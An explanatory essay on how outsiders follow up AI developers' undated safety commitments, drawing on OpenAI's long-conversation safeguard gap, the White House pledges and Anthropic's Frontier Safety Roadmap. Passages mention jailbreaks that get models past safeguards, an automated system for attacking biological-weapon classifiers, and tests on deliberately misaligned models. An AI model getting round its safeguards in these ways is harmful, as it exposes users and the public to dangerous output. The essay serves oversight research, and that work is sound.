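# Enforcing AI developers' commitments to fix known safety gaps without binding deadlines

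## What follow-up without a binding deadline involves

AI developers often know of weaknesses in their own safety measures, and they often promise to fix them without setting an enforceable deadline. Follow-up without a binding deadline means checking on such a promise repeatedly until the fix works or the checker turns to stronger pressure. Bank supervisors, transport safety investigators and human rights bodies have long worked this way, but the practice is new and uneven in AI.

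OpenAI made a promise of this kind in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening the safeguards so that they would hold in long conversations. It gave no completion date, so there was no point at which the work would be overdue.

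The weakness that OpenAI described is a *known safety gap*, a specific shortfall in a developer's safeguards, testing, security or disclosure that the developer has admitted or that someone else has shown to it. A *commitment* is a developer's promise to close a gap or meet a safety standard, whether or not any law backs it. A *target date* is the date by which the developer says it aims to finish, with no legal consequence for missing it. *Non-binding follow-up* is repeated checking on a commitment by someone who cannot impose a penalty merely because a date has passed. A regulator in this position may still be able to fine a company for misleading its customers, but not for being slow.

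### Where the commitments come from

Most of the promises that outsiders now try to follow up come from four sources. The first is a set of voluntary pledges that the Biden administration drew from leading AI companies in 2023, covering security testing, information sharing and the detection of AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that the pledges had no explicit rules and mostly concerned future action. The second is a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. The third is the published protocols themselves, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out the dangerous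 capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it applies. METR counted twelve of them in December 2025. The fourth and newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page of voluntary undertakings.

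These are mostly general promises, which can be followed up once someone identifies a specific shortfall. For example, a model may have crossed a danger threshold when the safeguard that the developer's framework requires at that threshold is not yet in place.

### The follow-up cycle

The cycle starts when someone identifies a gap and describes it well enough for others to recognise it. The developer may do this itself, as OpenAI did with long conversations, or an outside tester may do it.

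The developer then responds, and may deny that there is a gap. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, gives an example. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring models in that class to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. Until it is settled, the developer and its critics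 don't agree that there is a gap to fix.

If the developer accepts the finding, it can draw up an action plan, a written list of the steps, the people responsible and the target dates. A week after its admission about long conversations, OpenAI previewed its work for the next 120 days, through the end of December, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It promised parental controls "within the next month" and named four focus areas: people in crisis, emergency services, trusted contacts and teenagers. Long conversations were not among them. The nearest item was an undated plan to pass some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. Someone following up on the admission would have found a fairly detailed plan with no date for fixing the problem.

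After the plan, the developer issues periodic progress reports on what it has done. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) stated that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the figure relevant to the August admission, OpenAI's estimate that the updated model was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

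Seven months later, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that new updates had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases. A model that already responded safely more than 95 per cent of the time could not improve that much on the same measure, so the two figures must come from different tests or different ways of counting, and an outsider cannot combine them into one trend. OpenAI described the May tests as built from challenging cases, which may explain the difference, but it gave neither the starting rate nor the final one.

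This is why the cycle includes verification, in which someone other than the team that made the repair tests or inspects it to see whether it works. The October report included partial verification, since external experts reviewed more than 1,800 model outputs for it, according to The Decoder. The May figures came from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

The cycle then ends in closure or escalation. Closure is the decision that the gap is repaired and needs no more follow-up. If a closed gap returns, in the same product or in a later model, that is recurrence. Escalation is a move to a stronger form of pressure because the gap has stayed open. In May 2026, OpenAI called the work an "ongoing priority" and did not claim closure. Litigation had meanwhile brought stronger pressure. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions that a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving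 ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Litigation like this runs on its own timetable, whether or not follow-up has failed.

New findings also arrive before old ones are settled. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Those failures do not by themselves show whether the repair to long conversations worked, which would take a test aimed at that gap.

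### Who can run the cycle

A company's own board has the best access and the most direct power, because it can question executives and replace them. Under the Accord, each signatory is to designate an independent board committee to receive reports from internal teams and outside auditors and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. A board's weakness is that its members answer for the company's commercial success as well as its safety.

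An outside evaluator has some independence from the company but generally works on terms the company has agreed to. The Accord calls for an outside evaluator at each company. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who test for different things, and the public could learn little from a clean report on one company about how it compares with another.

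Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can test models with expert staff but typically depend on developers for access. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). What the government learns from this access may also not be made public. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish the voluntary framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Unless outsiders know what the reviewers look for, they can't tell whether a developer has fixed the problems found.

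A regulator can demand documents and bring cases. Crowell & Moring list the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general among the bodies now investigating alleged harms from AI. An investigation into a particular harm usually ends when the case does. Some regulators also act as *supervisors*, officials or bodies with continuing access to a company's information and discretion over how to respond. Banks have had supervisors for generations.

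A campaign group has the least access and works from public documents, tests of released products and questions to the press office. Asking a second time can still bring out more information. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, with much higher scores on a reasoning test. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, as its framework seemed to call for. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson first answered that the evaluations of the earlier model applied. After the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations, which it said confirmed that the model was safe to launch, but it gave the group no evaluation to read.

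### Promises, duties and dates

Discussions of AI commitments often don't distinguish between promises with no legal force, legal duties with no deadline, and deadlines with no penalty, even though these fail in different ways.

The Accord is a promise with no legal force. Its text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to an internal team that ensures "any issues are remediated". The quoted passages set no deadline for fixing issues and no penalty for failing to fix them. The signatories agree only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". A company that ignored such a promise would suffer only reputational damage, if any.

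California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework. The provision, as METR reproduces it, sets no deadline for repairing a safeguard that falls short, so a gap can stay open while the law is in force. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million each, according to Gallagher, who thinks the sum too small to deter companies of this size. Developers also write the frameworks they must follow, and Gallagher argues that nothing stops them from weakening a requirement they find inconvenient.

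Two months after the Accord was signed, following a meeting in December 2026, the White House announced that each signatory would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these dates but mentions no penalty for missing them. The dates are still useful, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But they are dates for setting up checks, and a company that hires an auditor by December has not committed to any date for fixing what the auditor finds.

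### Why commitments often lack dates

Some repairs are unsolved research problems. OpenAI could promise parental controls within a month because much of that work, such as linking two accounts or switching off a feature, is ordinary software engineering. The safeguards for long conversations depend on how a trained model behaves after many messages, and in August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make its models' behaviour robust across several conversations. Nine months later it called the recognition of risks that emerge only over time a "difficult, long-term challenge". Any deadline for such work is partly a guess, and a binding one might encourage the developer to meet it with something that passes a test but does little else. Delivering on time also doesn't prove that a fix works. TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*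 that parents were not getting the warnings they expected from a later set of protections for teenagers.

Models also change within months. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and by May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant. Even a timely repair to GPT-5 would have needed retesting on its successor. Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball makes a related argument that the technology moves too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. A statutory deadline for meeting a standard seems odd if the standard will soon be out of date.

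Companies also fear falling behind their rivals. Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI developer Anthropic, told *TIME* that his company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher also cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities would have forced a slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Binding deadlines would likewise give developers a reason to admit less, because admitting a gap would expose them to a penalty if they did not fix it in time. OpenAI might have been less candid about long conversations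 under such a rule. This is probably the best argument for leaving dates non-binding, though it is weaker for gaps that outsiders can find without the developer's help.

Governments may lack the power or the will to set deadlines. An administration that can only encourage developers to share a model before release cannot order them to fix a safety gap by a set date. Gallagher notes that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would override state AI laws but propose no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification.

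Still, a developer could postpone an undated promise forever. It could report progress at every stage, sincerely and even accurately, without ever having to say whether the work is done or has failed. Promises can also weaken when their sponsor leaves. After the 2024 presidential election, FedScoop asked sixteen signatories of the Biden-era pledges whether they would stick to them, and only some explicitly said yes. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, had predicted that companies would easily discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", since investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns.

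A target date does not ensure that a developer keeps its commitment on time, but it lets critics measure the delay. xAI published a draft framework made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a more complete one in August, six months past the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. Because xAI had set a date, Gallagher could state how late it was, which nobody can do for OpenAI's repair to long conversations.

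## Recording a gap so that its repair can be checked

Nobody can check a repair without a description of the fault. OpenAI's admission about long conversations included no failure rate or fixed test, so outsiders had no baseline for measuring the company's later improvements.

### How gaps come to light

Gaps come to light through developers' own admissions, outside tests, user complaints and incidents that have hurt somebody. The evidence depends on the source. A researcher usually provides steps for reproducing the failure, while a user may have only a screenshot. An incident proves that harm occurred, but its cause may be unknown.

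*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" as any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, even an implicit one. It defines an "incident" as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, so a researcher can record a flaw before it hurts anyone. These terms fit some safety gaps badly. If a developer never published a safety evaluation it promised, for example, nothing in the product has gone wrong, and a form for reporting flaws may have no place for the complaint.

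Large developers run separate channels for different kinds of report. Anthropic lists its channels on a web page about its voluntary commitments. They include a form for security vulnerabilities, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report faults) and an email address for users who find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Employees can report possible breaches of the company's safety policy anonymously.

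Many other AI companies have no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found none at 36 per cent of them. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. The policies more often covered faults that resemble ordinary security bugs. Model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by questioning it, was in scope 90 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for harmful output, 27 per cent for jailbreaks and 17 per cent for hallucination. Yet most of the 320 public incidents that the study compared with the policies concerned content safety. Companies are therefore least willing to accept reports of the failures that most often become public incidents. This is partly excusable, since a jailbreak has endless variants and it is unclear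 whether a developer can patch a model the way it patches a program.

### What an entry needs

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, where the reporter was, and whether the reporter reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Of these details, most forms included only the model's name. The missing details also matter for closing an entry, because a repair on a chatbot's own website may not reach the same model inside another company's product. If the entry names only the model, the developer could close it after repairing only the website.

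If an entry is to be closed later, it should describe the failure as observable behaviour. It should give the evidence, including the steps that reproduce the failure and how often they work, and list every affected product and version. One named person should be responsible for the repair, because members of a team can easily assume that someone else is doing it. The entry also needs a test, agreed before the work starts, to show whether the repair has succeeded.

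The test is harder to write for AI than for ordinary software. A model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and answer it the tenth, so one refusal proves little. The test should specify the number of attempts and the highest acceptable failure rate. The tester also needs some prompts that the developer has not seen, because the developer could otherwise train the model to handle only the known ones.

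Recent proposals deal mainly with getting reports to the right people. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, so the form has six required fields and up to thirty in all, with early answers determining which later questions appear. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can be illegal, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of taking the report. Other reports can go to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. This is useful because one flaw can affect many companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with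 competitors.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure coordination centres with a subscription system. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports about cybersecurity. The paper also proposes safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against outside testers who follow agreed rules in good faith.

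FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which leaves the reporter in control and prevents attackers from stealing a central stockpile of unrepaired flaws. But it also means that after a report is delivered, each recipient has to track the repair in its own way. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up the handling of reports.

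### Scoring the White House commitments

The pledges that the Biden administration collected from AI companies in 2023 show how hard it is to check promises without such entries. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. They applied these to the 16 companies that had signed, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024, and accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

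Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models, internally and with outside experts, for dangerous capabilities and societal harms | 3 | 35% |
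| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks, including bias and privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Help to address major social problems and educate the public about AI | 3 | 35% |

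The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 also outscored those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case a high score does not show that the pledge changed anything.

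The 92 per cent score for identifying AI-generated content is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received those points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators here were secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. Eleven companies scored zero. The published text lists Palantir among the eleven, but the score table credits it with all three indicators. Counting those points would raise the average from 17 to 23 per cent and leave ten companies at zero.

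A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may still have acted, since only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Anthropic, for example, received no point for limiting access because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights. Adobe scored zero on internal testing because it had not made clear which risks it tested its image generator for. It also scored zero on all three weight-security indicators, but there the researchers found no evidence. To tell partial evidence from none, a reader has to check the written justifications that Wang and colleagues published for every score.

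The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child sexual exploitation from being detected.

Companies have a fair reason not to describe their defences in full, since that would help an attacker. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each weight-security indicator using public documents, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

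Asking companies directly did not produce much more. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each commitment. Replying for Amazon, Schrantz (2025) described how the company encrypts customers' data and lets customers connect privately to its models, but did not mention who inside Amazon could copy the weights. In the same correspondence, Google did address weight security, saying that it keeps its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework with support from central security teams. That may all be true, but an outsider could not test it.

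Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also recommend that it suit the company's role, since a company that builds no models has few model weights to protect. Finally, the public should be able to verify the commitment, for instance through a report six months later on what the company did about each commitment, including whether it did anything it would not have done anyway.

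Bug bounties show why a commitment's wording matters. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the commitment was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models arguably satisfied it. He said OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues, whose assessment had a cut-off about five months later, gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outside reports. Either the programme had changed or they interpreted the promise differently from Stein-Perlman, and the commitment's wording isn't precise enough to tell which.

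### What has changed since the cut-off

The scores describe the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments to the actions it had taken, but in early 2025 the company removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, but without the public record it is much harder to check whether it does.

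By July 2026, the risk and security sections of Anthropic's commitments page cited international pledges, such as those made in Seoul, but not the White House pledges. In those sections, Anthropic states that it protects its models with two-party controls, access checks for each user, and multifactor authentication. An auditor could test that claim, but Anthropic does not say there how many people have access or whether their jobs require it.

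The law now also partly covers weight security. The framework Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 covers the protection of weights. Other signatories may also have disclosed more since 2024, so their old scores of zero are poor evidence of what they do now.

### Rewriting a promise on weight security

The 2023 commitment was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". A company could meet the literal wording by spending some money. The entry below restates part of the commitment as a gap that a checker could mark as closed. The developer and all the details are invented.

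| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure | 140 staff accounts can copy the full weights of Model A, but only 25 people need to do so for their work. Copying the weights triggers no alert. |
| Evidence | Access logs for March, and a trial on 2 April in which a tester copied a dummy file of the same size without anyone noticing. |
| Products affected | Model A, all versions adapted from it, and every stored copy, including backups. |
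| Person responsible | The head of infrastructure security, by name. |
| Target date | 30 June. |
| Test of repair | A tester from another team confirms that only the 25 approved accounts have access. The tester then tries to copy the weights from 20 other accounts and fails each time. Finally, the tester copies a dummy file from an approved account, and security staff receive an alert within 15 minutes. The tester repeats all of this on the next model before its release. |

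The developer would be unwise to publish the whole entry while 140 accounts still had access. It could announce at once that it had found a weakness in access control and aimed to fix it by 30 June. It could also give the details to an outside auditor and publish the test result afterwards.

Passing the test would close this gap, but one of the 25 approved people could still steal the weights, and the entry does not cover how securely the company stores its copies. A broad promise therefore needs several entries, and a developer may be tempted to write only the easy ones. Whoever follows up should compare the entries with the original promise to see what is missing.

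### Counting repairs

Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had published evidence of acting on their promises. If each gap is recorded so that its repair can be verified, a checker can also count how many gaps a developer has repaired. That count depends heavily on what qualifies as a repair, as a hypothetical developer with 20 recorded gaps illustrates.

| Measure | What counts | Gaps (invented) | Share of all 20 |
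|---|---|---|---|
| Reported repair | The developer says that it has fixed the gap. | 14 | 70% |
| Verified repair | Someone outside the repair team has run the test, and the repair passed. | 10 | 50% |
| Lasting repair | The repair also passes when a tester repeats the test on the next model. | 7 | 35% |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had fixed 70 per cent of its gaps even though, as a critic could point out, only 35 per cent had stayed fixed. Four of the reported repairs were not verified. The record should show whether those repairs failed the test, and so need more engineering, or still need to be tested. Another three repairs passed at first, but the gaps returned in the next model.

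All three percentages should use the same 20 gaps as the denominator. Dividing the seven lasting repairs by the ten verified ones would give 70 per cent again, but would leave out the ten gaps that never had a verified repair. If a developer withdraws a product before repairing it, the record should list that separately, because the replacement may have the same weakness.

Nobody can calculate the figure for lasting repairs until the next model exists, and doing so requires repeating a comparable test.

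A developer can improve any of these percentages by recording fewer gaps. If the developer in the example had left out the six gaps it had not fixed, it would have reported a repair rate of 100 per cent. A company that refuses reports of jailbreaks could look better than one that invites them, even if its products were less safe. Anyone comparing repair rates therefore needs to know which reports each company accepts.

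## Action plans and targets that companies set for themselves

Large safety fixes usually need people from several departments, most of whom have other work to do. An action plan can prompt them to start, but if nobody can penalise the company for being late, the plan depends on staff taking it seriously and on outsiders noticing when the company falls behind.

### How a plan can work without a penalty

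Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks seem to have come about this way. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content such as help with biological weapons. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partners offering the models elsewhere ran the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities.

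Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version of Anthropic's safety policy, credits the earlier versions with getting employees to cooperate on making its models resistant to jailbreaks. Those versions made this a public goal, so anyone whose decision put it at risk could expect an argument with senior staff. He doubts Anthropic would otherwise have achieved the same protection, but he is unsure the result was worth all the effort.

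Anthropic uses the term "forcing function" for a public goal that puts pressure on a company to meet it. Karnofsky thinks that public embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews can create enough pressure without the threat of a halt to development. Outsiders can add to it by asking about the goal when its target date arrives. But a company can escape most of this pressure by picking goals it would have met anyway, rewording a goal when the work falls short, or moving a date without telling anyone.

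### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, is the fullest public example of such a plan. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, requires the company to maintain the roadmap. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly, set new goals as it achieves old ones, and keep past versions available. It may change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it could not achieve them. The public version omits some details, but employees and the board see the full text.

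Anthropic (2026) gave target dates for seven goals in the version it published on 5 May. The table compares those goals with what Anthropic had reported by late November.

| Goal | Target date in May | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of two experimental security projects | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | "Broadly achieved", according to an update of 19 October |
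| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its Constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants the model to follow | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Build an internal method of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms outside bug hunters | 1 January 2027 | Declared met on 19 October |
| Investigate misuse of its products with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
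| Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with data centre and platform security added in October |

Anthropic has not marked any goal as missed. Someone who held it to the original dates and wording would give a less flattering account.

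On 5 May, ten days before it was due to finish the first phase of the experimental security projects, Anthropic postponed that phase to 30 September because it wanted the staff for the more basic improvements in the last row of the table. It gave notice, a reason and a new date, which is about as much as anyone can expect from a voluntary postponement. However, the May version of the plan mistakenly listed both 15 and 30 September as target dates, and Anthropic did not correct this until 29 July. A two-week discrepancy matters little for a research project, but a plan with no penalty relies on people knowing when the work is due.

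In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, and a tool for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had not focused on the accompanying physical security, so an outside tester might have called the prototype project partly complete.

Some goals are easy to meet. In April, Anthropic declared an earlier goal of launching the experimental projects complete after choosing two and starting work. Under another goal, added in October, Anthropic will publish by 15 January 2027 either a proposal for policies to control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. This goal prevents the company from quietly forgetting the subject, but almost any document would satisfy it.

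To meet its goal on attacking its own safeguards, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with outside bug hunters on eight questions, each tried against three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bug bounties took weeks or months. This is fairly strong evidence, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself, has yet to publish the full details, and tested only one kind of safeguard. The system also only finds weaknesses and does not fix them, and Anthropic did not mention in its update how many have since been fixed.

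### Rewording and retiring goals

Changes to a goal can be hard to classify, as with Anthropic's goal concerning Claude's Constitution. Anthropic had planned to check its training data systematically against the document. It tried this on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It also tested its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, but by its own account less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most useful.

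Stopping a check that finds nothing may be sensible, but Anthropic's short explanation doesn't make clear whether there was nothing to find or the check was bad at finding things. The retirement also left alignment as the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own. Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate most research, which it thinks could happen in early 2027.

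Anthropic had made an earlier change to the same goal in July that was easier to overlook. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes, but it "clarified" that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. The period therefore starts later than before, though there is a reasonable case for this, since the public document should match the models in use.

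Anthropic announced each of these changes in a dated log. In early 2025, by contrast, it had removed its White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice. Logging a change doesn't make up for a weaker goal, but it lets critics find the change and judge the company's explanation.

The log covers only the Roadmap, but a company can also change an obligation by redefining what triggers it. Anthropic revised the underlying policy four times between February and July. In version 3.0, stronger protections against novel biological weapons applied once a model could significantly help an expert-backed team cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires only damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist. The damage requirement is now easier to meet, while the requirement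 for the model's capability is probably harder. The October Roadmap still used the February wording, so anyone who read only the Roadmap would have had the wrong threshold.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap when it dropped a stricter promise. It had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

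Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, list several other commitments that the new version of the policy weakens or drops. Earlier versions set out safeguards for two levels of capability beyond current models, but the new one covers only the next level. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights was a future requirement and is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company also no longer promises that, once its models can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will make a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

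The new policy also leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may consider these risks unlikely to become catastrophic. That looks odd for cyber operations, since the Accord that Anthropic signed seven months later puts cybersecurity first among the areas companies should monitor.

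Existing protections stayed in place. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at a similar cost.

Anthropic's pause pledge always had an exception. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the second version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. They also note that some critics think the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

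### The argument over hard commitments

Karnofsky's main objection to the old commitments is that the policy based them on what would make the risk low rather than on what was achievable. Some of the safeguards this required, such as protecting weights from the best-resourced states, seemed impossible to build in time without stopping or nearly stopping development. He says staff worked urgently towards the earlier, more practical standard but found the next one too daunting and abstract to plan for. He compares the problem to a runner who will go faster trying for a personal best than for a world record.

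Karnofsky also thinks that rigid requirements misdirected effort. To protect its model weights, Anthropic put much of its work into limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, because the evidence of danger is likely to remain unclear for a long time. Anthropic introduced its current protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after running a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped work in that position would appear to be raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would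 treat the pause as an opportunity.

The record since February gives him some support. Anthropic postponed the experimental projects to speed up basic security work, which is the kind of choice he wanted the policy to allow. It is too early to tell whether that was a good choice, because the basic improvements are not due until July 2027. Anthropic also met an ambitious goal early when it built the automated attack system. That fits his theory about achievable targets, although such systems become easier to build as models improve, and Anthropic might have built this one without a public goal.

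There is also some evidence against Karnofsky's view. In late March, Anthropic finished an internal report on data retention. A few days later it promised that, within six weeks of the report's completion, it would either set a follow-up goal or announce that it would not. In May it kept that promise by announcing that it would not set one, because other internal processes would provide enough pressure. If internal pressure is enough for a major safety project like this one, published dates may matter less to Anthropic's staff than Karnofsky hopes. The decision also leaves outsiders without a date on which to ask about the project.

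Karnofsky's argument that the old rules discouraged honesty is harder to test. In October, Anthropic volunteered that it had done less testing with misaligned models than it intended and had left physical security out of its prototypes. It might have been less open if either admission had triggered a pause. But neither admission did Anthropic much harm, and the argument will be better tested when the company has to report failure on something that customers or investors care about.

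Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw a choice between dropping the pledge openly and keeping it until the company had to use the escape clause. They preferred an honest, weaker policy because the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little to the overall danger, even if they added a lot.

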